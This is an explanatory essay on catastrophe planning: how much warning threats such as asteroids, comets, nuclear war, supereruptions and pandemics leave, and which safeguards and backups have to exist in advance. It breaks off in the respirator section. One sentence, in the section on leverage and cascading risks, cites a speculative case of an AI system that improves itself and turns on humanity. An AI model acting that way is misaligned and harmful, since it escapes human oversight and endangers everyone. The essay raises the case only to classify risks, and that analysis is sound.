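# Sudden and slow catastrophes: how much time a threat leaves, and which safeguards and backups must exist beforehand

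## How fast a threat arrives, and what counts as a backup

A large asteroid impact does global damage at once, while an epidemic grows through stages at which people can act. Planners have to treat the two differently, because a safeguard helps only if it works by the time people need it. Health authorities can begin some measures against an epidemic after the first cases appear, but a food reserve has to be started before the day of an impact. For the worst cases, planners also consider backups, which are people, living material or records kept so that humanity or civilisation can continue after the rest is lost.

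### How bad a catastrophe has to be

A *global catastrophe* does serious damage worldwide, but humanity may survive it and recover. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, meaning roughly the good futures still open to it. That wording derives from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which used the term for dangers that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three ways of losing that potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) adds that the extinction has to be premature, since humanity will die out eventually anyway.

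Researchers have not agreed on how much harm makes a catastrophe global. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports two thresholds. Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 per cent of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. The choice of threshold matters far less for planning than whether humanity can recover, because the purpose of a backup is to help the survivors of a global catastrophe do so.

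### Sudden, slow, and compared with what

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which maintains a standard vocabulary for disasters, defines a slow-onset disaster in *Disaster* (2017) as one that emerges gradually, such as drought, sea-level rise or epidemic disease. A sudden-onset disaster follows an event that emerges "quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake or a chemical explosion. These definitions are awkward for someone deciding which safeguards to build. They group quick events with unexpected ones, but astronomers might expect an asteroid impact for decades and it would still do its damage at once. They also class epidemics as gradual, but an epidemic that crosses the world in months is slow only compared with something like an earthquake, and very fast compared with the time it takes to build a vaccine factory.

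For planning, it is better to classify threats by whether people have time to build new safeguards after the damage begins. The damage from a *sudden-onset threat* reaches global scale before they can build them, while the damage from a *slow-onset threat* grows slowly enough that they can. Because the time is counted from the first damage, an impact is sudden even if astronomers predicted it long ago.

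In discussing very fast threats, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) note in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that which timescales count as fast depends on how fast people can respond. Technical and institutional progress may bring both faster threats and faster responses. So calling a threat fast means little without naming the safeguard.

A safeguard's *lead time* is the time from the decision to create it until the day it works. Its *usable warning* is the time from an alarm that people would act on until the last moment at which the safeguard still works. If the usable warning is at least as long as the lead time, people can wait for the alarm before creating the safeguard; otherwise it must exist beforehand. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a credible alarm comes eight months before harvests fail. A rationing plan that takes two months to write can be left until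 the alarm, but a food factory that takes three years to build must already exist.

The time people have to act on a warning is often shorter than it looks. It starts late when people don't notice the harm or don't believe in it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people had been burning fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they realised that this contributed to climate change. It can also end early. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Ord dates a catastrophe with delayed effects by the point of no return, not by when the damage arrives. By that measure, the last chance to prevent a slow catastrophe may pass before anyone has suffered from it.

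Classifications of existential risk have included suddenness from early on. Bostrom sorted these risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", where a bang is extinction by a relatively sudden disaster. But his classes mainly separate kinds of outcome, so a planner can't use them to work out how fast a threat would arrive.

### Three clocks

People ask how long a threat takes as though the answer were one number. There are at least three, and it helps to give them names:

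- The *approach time* is the time before the first damage.
- The *growth time* is the time from the first damage to global scale.
- The *duration* is how long the harmful conditions last.

A threat can take a long time to approach and still leave no time to contain it once it arrives. If astronomers find an asteroid early, people may be able to deflect it or prepare for it, but once it hits there is no small-scale stage at which to contain the damage. A catastrophe with a short growth time can also last for years. The dust from a large impact could stop people from growing food for many years. In the nuclear winter scenarios that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, smoke from burning cities, industrial sites and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and also disrupts sunlight for years. Modelling teams disagree about how much soot a war would produce, and so about how severe the effect would be.

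| Threat | Approach time | Growth time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Depends on detection; possibly none | Practically none | Years, if dust blocks farming |
| Nuclear war with nuclear winter | The length of the crisis; possibly none after a false alarm | Short, with few steps | Years of reduced sunlight |
| Epidemic | Possibly none, if the first cases are the first sign | Many steps of spread | As long as the disease keeps spreading |
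| Extreme climate change | Decades, partly unnoticed | Gradual | Possibly permanent |

Approach time limits what people can still prevent or prepare, growth time limits what they can contain, and duration determines how much they need to have stored.

One objection to clocks of this kind is that they need an event to start them. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that research on existential risk has concentrated on discrete events that kill directly and quickly. They treat risk as a product of hazard (the external peril), vulnerability (weakness within human systems) and exposure (the contact between the two), and they argue that indirect paths over longer periods can lead to the same outcome. The objection is a fair one against the middle clock, because an institution that decays over a century has no obvious day of first damage. It matters less for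 usable warning, which needs only an alarm and a last useful moment, though both may be very hard to identify in such a case. Liu and colleagues also suggest that slow paths may be more probable, and they give reasons to take this seriously but no estimate.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Harmful events happen all the time, but almost none come close to ending humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues attribute this to three layers of defence.

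*Prevention* keeps catastrophes from starting. People tend to avoid and discourage what hurts them, and they can act in advance against some natural threats, for example by deflecting an asteroid. *Response* keeps a catastrophe from reaching global scale. Once the harm is obvious, people may cooperate to limit it. *Resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from becoming extinction. People live scattered across the planet, some without outside contact for months at a time and some with several years of stored food. Even a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

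For a given threat over a given period, let *c* be the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the probability that it then gets past response and becomes global, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience and kills everyone. The probability of extinction from that threat is

p = c × g × e

If a threat has c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.02 (again invented figures), then p = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three factors lowers p to one in two thousand. The effect of subtracting a fixed amount, however, depends on the factor. Taking 0.01 off c lowers p by a tenth, to 0.0009, while taking 0.01 off e halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with a given budget. Because the cheap improvements in any layer run out, a large enough budget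 usually ends up spread over all three.

The formula is hard to dispute, since extinction requires all three failures in turn, and multiplying conditional probabilities gives the chance of that. Any doubt is about the inputs, because unprecedented events have no track record from which to estimate them. The advice about halving is also a simplification, as the paper acknowledges, because a measure in one layer can alter another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow both the spread and research on a treatment. Catastrophes can also interact, as one global catastrophe may weaken the defences enough for a second, soon after, to cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. This is another reason to care about duration.

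### Why a large risk leaves response almost nothing to do

The response layer can work only during the growth time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort threats by how much damage there already is when people could first react, and by the steps in which the rest arrives.

If the damage is already enormous at that moment, the risk is *large*, and the standard example is an asteroid. If the damage starts small and then jumps by a huge factor in a few steps, the risk works by *leverage*. Nuclear war is an example, because a few people linked to a chain of command can set off the whole arsenal. Leverage is usually found in systems that concentrate power or control. It leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one of the jumps would greatly reduce the damage. If the damage grows through many moderate steps, as in an epidemic, the risk is *cascading*.

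How a threat is classified can depend on details that nobody knows yet. The paper considers the speculative case of an AI system that rapidly improves itself and turns on humanity. It assumes leverage if a single algorithmic advance triggers the process, but allows that the process might instead be a rapid cascade.

Response can do the most against cascading risks, but only if people notice the damage early, cooperate, and act soon after noticing. A pathogen with a long incubation period can spread widely before anyone notices it. Although cascading risks leave time to respond, some preparation beforehand still helps. To shorten the delay between noticing and acting, the paper recommends keeping response capabilities continuously ready and having plans that people can carry out quickly.

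A large risk leaves none of that time. Suppose that over some period the chance of a large impact is *c* = 0.001, that *g* = 0.99, and that *e* = 0.1. The product is about one in ten thousand. To halve it through *g*, people would have to stop roughly half of all such impacts from becoming global catastrophes after the asteroid had struck, when there is no time to act. People could at least attempt to halve *c* by finding and deflecting asteroids, or *e* by securing food production. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that money for a threat of this kind should go to prevention and resilience, not to futile responses.

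The word "almost" is needed because the paper's response layer includes any measure that limits the damage once it has begun, even one prepared years earlier. A little work therefore remains in that layer even for an asteroid, and all of it has to happen before the impact.

### Backups, refuges and successors

Backups belong to the resilience layer and affect *e*. Isolated peoples and submarine crews already serve as accidental backups, and researchers disagree about how much purpose-built ones would add.

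A *refuge* is a place where a group can survive a global catastrophe and from which it can rebuild. People live in an *occupied refuge* at all times. A *standby shelter* is a refuge that its owners keep in working order and enter only after an alarm, so, unlike an occupied refuge, it depends on usable warning. Either kind needs at least a *minimum viable population*, the smallest group with an acceptable chance of lasting for a stated number of generations.

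Whether a refuge counts as a backup depends on how the catastrophe reaches people, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several routes. Something that strikes everywhere people could live, such as a gamma-ray burst that is deadly across the whole planet, leaves no safe place on Earth for an ordinary refuge. A disease that people carry with them may never reach an isolated, self-sufficient community, so that community could be an excellent backup against a pandemic. It could still be a poor backup against an enemy who knows where it is, because a deliberate enemy can search for survivors and anticipate their plans.

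Having many backups is not enough, because a single event or shared weakness can disable several at once. This is called a *common-cause failure*. For example, ten copies of a plan for a power cut are of little use if all ten are on computers without power.

People may also survive a catastrophe without fully recovering from it. The paper describes people who live through a nuclear war, never regain advanced technology, and later die out in another disaster that a more capable civilisation could easily have avoided. That is the case for protecting people and also keeping living material and records, such as seeds for the next harvest or instructions for making things the survivors no longer know how to make.

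The *successor* is whoever carries on after a catastrophe. Usually this means surviving humans, but it could mean people restored from stored material, or another intelligent species or system. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) counts as human any civilisation that traces back to the present population, including one led by beings that humans or their descendants engineered. An intelligent species that evolved independently from other animals would fall outside that definition. Greaves would not rule it out, because on her account the replacement of humans by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if the newcomers have the intelligence and the capacity for experience that made humans matter. A planner who accepts her view has a reason to store things for readers who share no language with the people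 who packed the archive, and perhaps no ancestors within the last few million years.

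## Estimating how much usable time a threat leaves

A safeguard can wait for an alarm if its lead time fits within the usable warning. That comparison assumes that people decide on the day of the alarm, and they seldom do. Someone has to check the evidence, find the money and settle who is in charge. The *decision delay* is the time between the alarm and the decision, and the full test is

decision delay + lead time ≤ usable warning

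The rationing plan in the earlier example takes two months to write, and the alarm comes eight months before harvests fail. The plan will be ready in time if officials take five months to decide (5 + 2 = 7) but not if they take seven (7 + 2 = 9). When a safeguard would not be ready in time, planners have to create it beforehand or shorten the delay or the lead time.

Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, derives a condition of the same form for settlements in space. Detecting a failure, isolating it and restoring the service must together take less time than the stores last. The stores must supply what the failure cuts off, since clean water doesn't help when a habitat loses air pressure. A pressure breach leaves minutes, a fault in gas processing leaves hours or days, and replacing a crop takes months. Turyshev also counts capacity as ready only once it works at its destination,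 so cargo in transit doesn't count. Likewise, a food factory that is on order but not yet built doesn't count as ready capacity.

The amount of usable warning therefore depends on both the threat and the safeguard. One proposal for deflecting asteroids is to paint them, so that sunlight pushes on them differently. *Painting Asteroids for Planetary Defense* (2021) estimates that, once painted, a 50-metre asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth would take 200 to 300 years to shift enough for a clear miss. Evacuation of the impact area could wait until the impact was imminent, so its deadline would fall centuries after the deadline for painting.

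### How hard an asteroid needs pushing

The Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that reaches the crossing point a few minutes early or late will miss. A small push forward along its path puts the asteroid on a slightly larger orbit. Each lap then takes a little longer, so the delay grows with every lap.

For a nearly circular orbit, a change of speed Δv lengthens each lap by the fraction 3Δv/v, where v is the asteroid's orbital speed. After a time t, the asteroid is about 3Δv × t behind its old position. To shift it by one Earth radius R, which is 6,378 kilometres, the push must be

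Δv = R / 3t ≈ 0.07 metres per second ÷ years of lead

The asteroid's velocity must change by about 7 millimetres per second if it is pushed ten years before the predicted impact, but by about 7 centimetres per second if it is pushed only one year before.

Ahrens and Harris (1992), in *Near Earth asteroid orbit perturbation and fragmentation*, concluded that practical deflection requires reaching the asteroid years to decades before its encounter with Earth. Bombardelli and Bau, in *Accurate analytical approximation of asteroid deflection with constant tangential thrust*, credit them with first showing that a small change of speed is enough if it is made early.

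The formula is only a rough guide. Carusi, Perozzi and Scholl (2005), in *Mitigation strategy*, describe a simulation of a fictitious asteroid called Aramis. In the most favourable case, the push needed fifty years before impact was about 0.16 millimetres per second. The formula gives 1.4, nearly nine times as much. The simulated push came at the asteroid's closest point to the Sun, where a push is most effective, and in the easier of two directions. For short lead times the formula gives too small a push, because its factor of three builds up over whole orbits. A push a few weeks before impact moves the asteroid off its old course in nearly a straight line, so it has to be about three times what the formula gives.

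Some asteroids also pass through a region near the Earth, called a keyhole, where the Earth's gravity changes their orbit so that they hit the Earth years later. Making an asteroid miss a keyhole takes a much smaller push than making it miss a planet. *Threat Mitigation*, a 2006 paper on deflection, examines the case of Apophis, an asteroid that then seemed to have a small chance of passing through a keyhole in 2029 and hitting the Earth in 2036. Before 2020, a push of 0.0005 millimetres per second might have been enough. After the 2029 pass, it would have taken about 5 centimetres per second, or 100,000 times as much. The time for a very gentle push would therefore have run out seven years before the impact. Astronomers have since ruled out the keyhole passage.

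### Finding the last useful day

A *kinetic impactor* is a spacecraft that rams an asteroid. If a spacecraft of mass m hits an asteroid of mass M at relative speed U, the asteroid's speed changes by

Δv = β × m × U / M

The factor β is 1 if the asteroid simply absorbs the spacecraft. It is higher if the crash throws debris backwards, because the debris pushes the asteroid as exhaust pushes a rocket.

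An asteroid 200 metres wide with a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre has a mass of about 8.4 billion kilograms. If a five-tonne spacecraft hits it at 10 kilometres per second, with β = 1, the asteroid's speed changes by about 6 millimetres per second. By the approximation, that is enough only if the spacecraft hits at least roughly twelve years before the asteroid would hit Earth.

The estimate must also account for the mission's lead time. The US National Academies' *Mitigation*, a chapter of a 2010 report on near-Earth objects, estimates that designing, building and launching a mission takes more than half a decade. A working allowance is six years for these steps and one for the flight.

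- If astronomers raise the alarm 25 years before the impact, the usable warning is 13 years and the lead time is seven, so governments can spend up to six years deciding.
- If the alarm comes 18 years before the impact, the usable warning is only six years. The mission fails the test even if governments decide on the first day.

An asteroid half as wide has an eighth of the mass, so the same spacecraft could hit it as late as a year and a half before the impact. The usable warning time therefore depends heavily on the asteroid's size, which astronomers often know only roughly when they raise the alarm.

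A heavier spacecraft can also reduce the warning time needed. *Assembled Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Asteroids* (2020) studies a design that keeps the last stage of the rocket attached, so that its mass adds to the force of the collision. Launched ten years before the impact, one such impactor shifts the simulated asteroid by about 399 kilometres, while an ordinary one launched 25 years ahead shifts it by about 225. The design therefore makes up for at least fifteen years of lost warning in this case. Deflecting an asteroid like Bennu, a well-studied body roughly 500 metres wide, within ten years would still take nine launches of this kind, or 32 ordinary ones.

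### Matching the safeguard to the warning

The National Academies sort the options by the size of the asteroid and the time left. They count that time from the decision to act, so it doesn't include the time spent deciding.

| Safeguard | How it works | Where it fits | Time needed after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defence | People shelter or leave the area | The smallest and largest threats, and any threat with very little warning | Short |
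| Gravity tractor | A spacecraft hovers nearby and its gravity pulls the asteroid | Under a tenth of medium-sized threats | Usually decades |
| Kinetic impactor | A spacecraft rams the asteroid | Most medium-sized threats | Years to decades |
| Nuclear device | A blast near the surface boils off rock, and the asteroid recoils | Large threats, and medium-sized ones with short warning | Years to decades |

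A gravity tractor can take forty years to deflect an asteroid. In the National Academies' rough schedule, building the spacecraft and flying it to the asteroid takes somewhat less than a decade. The tractor then pulls for a decade, and the small change in the asteroid's path needs more than two further decades to grow large enough for the asteroid to miss Earth. Even with that much time, the method works only on asteroids up to about 100 metres wide, unless there is a keyhole to avoid. Its advantage is precision, so it can also correct the result of a cruder method.

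Kinetic impactors and nuclear devices have the same range of times in the table, but a nuclear device can move much larger bodies. In one set of simulations, a blast about 150 metres above a kilometre-wide asteroid changed its speed by 2.2 to 2.4 centimetres per second and left about 97.5 per cent of it in one piece. Under the approximation, a push of that size needs only about three years of lead time. That is optimistic for a porous body, because the simulated asteroids were uniform and real ones vary widely in structure.

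The nuclear case also shows that a planner can shorten a lead time without building the whole safeguard. The explosives already exist. The container and fuse take longest because they must work at interplanetary speeds, and the National Academies doubt that engineers could easily build them and fit them to a rocket in under a year. If engineers designed and tested those parts in advance, the time from decision to launch might fall by as much as a hundredfold. This would provide some of the benefit of keeping a finished spacecraft in storage, presumably at much lower cost.

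For asteroids from tens of metres to perhaps 100 metres wide, evacuation is often the cheapest way to save lives, and it can still work if it starts shortly before impact. It can't replace deflection for a very large asteroid, because evacuees could still starve if harvests failed everywhere.

### What DART did, and how long it took

On 26 September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) changed an asteroid's orbit on purpose for the first time. It crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid called Didymos. *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (2023) reports that DART's navigation system took over from human controllers about four hours before the crash and stopped manoeuvring two and a half minutes before it, so that the last pictures would be sharp.

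Telescopes on the ground timed Dimorphos's orbits before and after the impact. Thomas, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that each orbit had become 33 minutes shorter, give or take one minute. They inferred that the debris had added substantially to the momentum delivered by the spacecraft. That is encouraging, because the National Academies had treated the size of β as a major uncertainty. But the result comes from a single asteroid, and a more porous one might throw off much less debris.

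DART changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.7 millimetres per second, according to *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024). By the approximation, an asteroid on course for the Earth would need about 26 years to drift clear after a push of that size. DART proved that the method works, but a spacecraft of its size would be too weak to deflect many asteroids as large as Dimorphos unless it reached them decades before impact.

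NASA approved DART's preliminary design phase in June 2017 and launched the spacecraft in November 2021. That interval of about four years and five months is somewhat less than the National Academies' estimate of more than half a decade, and the flight to Dimorphos added another ten months. Space agencies had been studying the idea since the early 2010s, however, so counting from approval leaves out years of preparation. DART's planners also chose their target because it was easy to reach and astronomers already knew it well, a choice they would not have with a real threat. DART was never an emergency, though, and a government in a hurry could spend more money to finish sooner.

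### Surveyed asteroids and unannounced comets

Astronomers can give long warning of an asteroid impact only if they have already found the asteroid. By the mid-2010s, surveys had found over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. Astronomers can typically project the orbits of catalogued asteroids a century or two ahead, so a threat from one of them should leave decades to act.

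The catalogue is less complete for smaller asteroids. In 2025 it still held fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres, though the new Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope should find many of the rest. Other telescopes are built to spot asteroids on their final approach if nobody has found them earlier. The team behind one such network, ATLAS, expected it to give about one week of warning for a 50-metre asteroid and three weeks for a 150-metre one. That is enough time to evacuate a town that already has a plan, but not to build a spacecraft.

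Long-period comets are a harder problem because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can't see them. Astronomers discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and 21 months later, in October 2014, it passed about 140,000 kilometres from Mars, well under half the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

Suppose that comet had been heading for the Earth. The National Academies give two sample routes for sending a half-tonne payload to a long-period comet, which require a launch 130 or 200 days before impact. Out of 21 months, that would have left 15 to 17 months to confirm the orbit, decide what to do, and design, build and launch a spacecraft. The last three steps alone usually take over five years. Defending against such comets therefore calls for a spacecraft that is ready to launch when the decision comes, as the National Academies conclude.

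A spacecraft on standby is necessary for this threat but may well fail. On those two routes it meets the comet only 34 or 40 days before the impact, and moving the comet by one Earth radius in that time requires changing its velocity by about 2 metres per second. That is roughly a hundred times the change the simulated blast gave a kilometre-wide asteroid, and several times the speed at which loose rock escapes from such a body. A push that hard would probably break a comet apart, and large fragments could still hit the Earth. This risk strengthens the case for measures that help after an impact.

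### How the 2024 YR4 alarm developed

Planners faced a real test with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide. Astronomers found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had flown past the Earth. Its calculated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose above 3 per cent in February 2025, then fell to almost zero within days, and further observations ruled out that impact.

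The method produces this rise and fall even when all the calculations are correct, though it can look like a mistake followed by a correction. Early observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the date of the possible impact, and the Earth covers part of the strip. If, for illustration, the strip is a million kilometres long, the Earth's 12,700 kilometres are about 1.3 per cent of it. If better observations cut the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance of impact rises to 3.2 per cent. One more cut usually leaves the Earth outside, and the chance falls to zero. About 97 in 100 alarms announced at a 3 per cent chance should end this way, and in the other three the chance will keep rising.

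The time to deflect asteroid 2024 YR4 was running out while its chance of hitting Earth was still uncertain. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), written in February of that year, examined spacecraft that could fly past the asteroid in 2028 or 2032, and took its mass to be 290 million kilograms. By the approximation, a spacecraft striking it in 2028, four years before the possible impact, would have had to change its speed by about 17.5 millimetres per second. A half-tonne impactor travelling at 10 kilometres per second could have done that. A spacecraft of that size is not hard to build, but a normal programme takes more than five years and would have missed the 2028 encounter even if it had started on the day the asteroid was discovered. A later strike would have needed a heavier spacecraft and left less time to try again if it failed.

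The alarm came late for deflection, but an evacuation plan could have waited for years while astronomers narrowed down the impact area. After an alarm like this one, it would make sense to start with cheap steps that keep deflection possible, such as designing a mission and booking a rocket, and to cancel them if the chance of impact falls. The February analysis also worked out a deflection to prevent an impact on the Moon, which was still possible at the time.

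### Two mistakes in counting the time

The literature uses "warning time" for two different periods. Carusi and colleagues count it from the discovery of a dangerous object to its impact, while the National Academies count it from the decision to prevent the impact. A reader who takes a discovery date from one source and a required warning time from the other will treat the day of discovery as the day of decision and leave out the delay between them.

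The gap between warning time and usable time can decide whether a response works. The National Academies suggest that, with ten years of warning, a crash programme that launches ten spacecraft in four or five years might deflect an asteroid half a kilometre wide. Suppose the ten years run from discovery, and governments take four of them to confirm the orbit and agree who pays. If the launches take another five years, the last spacecraft leaves with a year to go, too late for most of the effect of an early push. The National Academies also warn that long warning may lead to indecision, because it is usually very uncertain whether an impact decades away will happen. For a ten-kilometre asteroid found without many years to spare, they think the only option might be to break it up. That would probably require a system on permanent standby and a decision made long before the probability of impact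 was high.

The other mistake is to plan for the average warning time. Suppose that nine possible threats would each give fifty years of usable warning and a tenth would give six months. The average is about 45 years, which is more than enough for a spacecraft with a seven-year lead time, but the spacecraft won't be ready if the tenth threat is the one that arrives.

The median is also a poor guide to the push needed to deflect an asteroid. *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) reports on simulations of 10,000 imaginary asteroids with orbits that match the real range of impactors. Some needed ten times the median push, and others a tenth of it. Those that needed the most were mostly asteroids that approach the Earth from behind, or that the Earth catches up with. A spacecraft built for the median would be too weak for half of the asteroids. *The Effect of Warning Time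 on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (Greenstreet, 2019) describes a group that needed up to twenty times less push than most, often because they pass close to a planet before the impact. Such a pass also makes it hard to tell whether they will hit the Earth, so decisions about these asteroids may be delayed the longest.

The shortest conceivable warning is zero for nearly every threat, so planners have to choose a cut-off, such as a warning time that 95% of threats would exceed. They need to choose a shorter time where failure would be worse.

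### Warning, spread and duration for six threats

The evidence for other threats is much weaker than for asteroids, whose orbits astronomers can calculate. Nobody has ever monitored the build-up to a supereruption, so the table uses the far smaller eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991. A supereruption might give longer or shorter notice, and its cooling would probably last longer. The pandemic row is also based on a single case, COVID-19. A political crisis may give weeks of general warning before a nuclear war, but the only unmistakable warning is the launch of the missiles, and by then it is too late to set up almost any new safeguard.

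| Threat | Typical warning before the first damage | Shortest case to consider | Time to global scale | How long the harm lasts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Decades, if it is in the catalogue | None | At once | Possibly many years without normal farming | Survey results; Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
| Long-period comet | Months to about two years | Months or less | At once | As for an asteroid of similar energy | Siding Spring; National Academies |
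| Supereruption | Unknown; about ten weeks at Pinatubo | Possibly days | Weeks; Pinatubo's cloud circled the Earth in about three | Years; about two of cooling after Pinatubo | Pinatubo, 1991 |
| Nuclear war | Days or weeks of crisis | Half an hour or less of missile flight | Hours to days for the attacks | Years, if smoke blocks sunlight | Missile flight times; ÓhÉigeartaigh on nuclear winter |
| Pandemic | Usually none, because the first cases are the alarm | None, with silent spread | About ten weeks from the first report to the WHO calling COVID-19 a pandemic | Over three years as a WHO emergency | COVID-19, 2019–2023 |
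| Gradual climate change | Decades, much of it unrecognised | Less, if warming is faster than expected | Decades | Centuries, or permanent | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues on late recognition; otherwise a rough judgement |

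## Sorting safeguards into those that can wait and those that cannot

Pandemics are a useful case for working out which safeguards can wait, because they require several safeguards with very different lead times and can do their harm within weeks or only after years.

### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which a disease that spreads between people could bring down a society. In a *wildfire* pandemic, a very contagious and visibly deadly disease kills or frightens off the workers who supply food, water, power and law enforcement. Everyone else can stay at home for a while, but only if those workers carry on. Once deliveries stop, people have to go out for supplies, which spreads the disease and disrupts more services.

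Fear could cause this even if the risk of infection were low, because workers may refuse to risk carrying a deadly virus home to their families. Nobody knows how deadly the disease would have to be. In the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, about a tenth of patients died, and some families tried to stop nurses from going to work, but most health workers kept doing their jobs. Gopal and colleagues therefore assume that a wildfire pandemic would have to kill at least a fifth of patients, but this is a guess from one outbreak, and nurses may accept more risk than lorry drivers would.

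In a *stealth* pandemic, an infection with few early symptoms spreads through most of humanity before anyone sees serious harm. Such a delay can last more than 20 years. HIV was already spreading by 1959, but doctors first reported an unusual cluster of immune deficiencies in 1981. HIV spreads slowly, whereas a stealth pandemic would have a similarly long delay but spread much faster.

A stealth pandemic therefore spreads quickly but does its harm slowly, so planners face two deadlines. The chance to prevent most infections may end within weeks or months, before anyone is ill. The chance to treat infected people lasts until they fall ill, which Gopal and colleagues expect to be at least a year later. A treatment might therefore arrive in time even if masks arrived far too late.

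### How many days the doublings leave

While an epidemic grows at a steady rate, the number of infections doubles in a fixed time. The time it takes to grow from one size to another is

time = doubling time × log₂(final size ÷ starting size)

Suppose health authorities notice an outbreak at 1,000 infections and want to act before it reaches 80 million, about 1 per cent of humanity. The outbreak has to grow 80,000-fold, which takes about 16.3 doublings. If the authorities notice it at 100 infections instead, they gain another 3.3 doublings.

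| | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 80 million infections | 49 days | 163 days |
| From 100 to 80 million infections | 59 days | 196 days |
| Gain from detecting at a tenth of the size | 10 days | 33 days |
| Infections 100 days after an alarm at 1,000 | Past 80 million since day 49 | About 1 million |

In real epidemics, the doubling time changes as people change their behaviour and, eventually, fewer people are left to infect. But the formula is good enough to show which safeguards could not be ready in time.

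Early detection gains less time the faster a disease spreads. At a three-day doubling time, even noticing the first infection would leave only about 79 days before the outbreak reached 80 million. Slowing the spread can gain more. If people stretched the doubling time from three days to six from the day of the alarm, the 49 days left after the alarm would become 98. That is about five times the gain from detecting the outbreak at a tenth of the size. People could slow the spread this way only if the equipment and plans were ready when the alarm came.

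### What a vaccine in 100 days would achieve

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks progress on an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. If infections doubled every ten days, a vaccine that met the target would arrive at about a million infections, two months before they reached 80 million. If they doubled every three days, it would arrive seven weeks after they reached 80 million.

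An authorised vaccine protects a population only after factories have made the doses and clinics have given them. The US government's version of the goal allows another 30 days to supply the whole country. To keep infections under 80 million for all 130 days, people would have to slow the spread until infections doubled only about every eight days. Even that schedule is far faster than anything achieved so far. Gopal and colleagues calculate that it took 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. The Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced.

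It also matters when the 100 days begin. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* counts from when a threat is identified, while the same outlet's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic*, on the Secretariat's previous report, counts from when an international health emergency is declared. For COVID-19, that declaration came 30 days after the first report to the World Health Organization. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in 30 days.

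Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tested the 130-day schedule against a fast pandemic in the United States. They assumed that the government reacts at once, that the public complies fully, and that infections double every 3.43 days, as they did in China's Hubei province after the lockdowns of January 2020. Starting from one infection, half of the country's 16 million vital workers would be infected by day 79:

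3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

Even this near-ideal response would leave a gap of about seven weeks before the vaccine reached everyone. Patel and colleagues chose an extreme pathogen as a safety margin and are not confident that one like it could exist. But they left out workers staying away from their jobs out of fear, which is the main danger in the wildfire scenario.

In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warned in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* that readiness was becoming "increasingly fragile". According to Health Policy Watch, the Secretariat's report found the 100-day target out of reach in many areas, because research investment is falling and depends on a few funders. Regulators approved only one new treatment, for Ebola, in the period that the previous report covered. The Secretariat itself will operate only until March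 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders.

A drug or vaccine stocked for a known disease will probably not work against a new one, so researchers usually have to develop a vaccine after the new disease is detected. But the factories, trial sites and funding must already exist, or setting them up will use up the 100 days meant for developing the vaccine.

### Respirators for the workers who cannot stop

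Until a vaccine arrives, vital workers need protection that works against any airborne disease. Patel and colleagues calculated how much. A respirator's *inward protection factor* is the number by which it divides the particles its wearer breathes in. Its *outward protection factor* does the same for the particles an infected wearer breathes out. If everyone in a workplace wears a respirator and air cleaners are running, the condition for a severe pathogen is roughly

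inward factor × outward factor × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000

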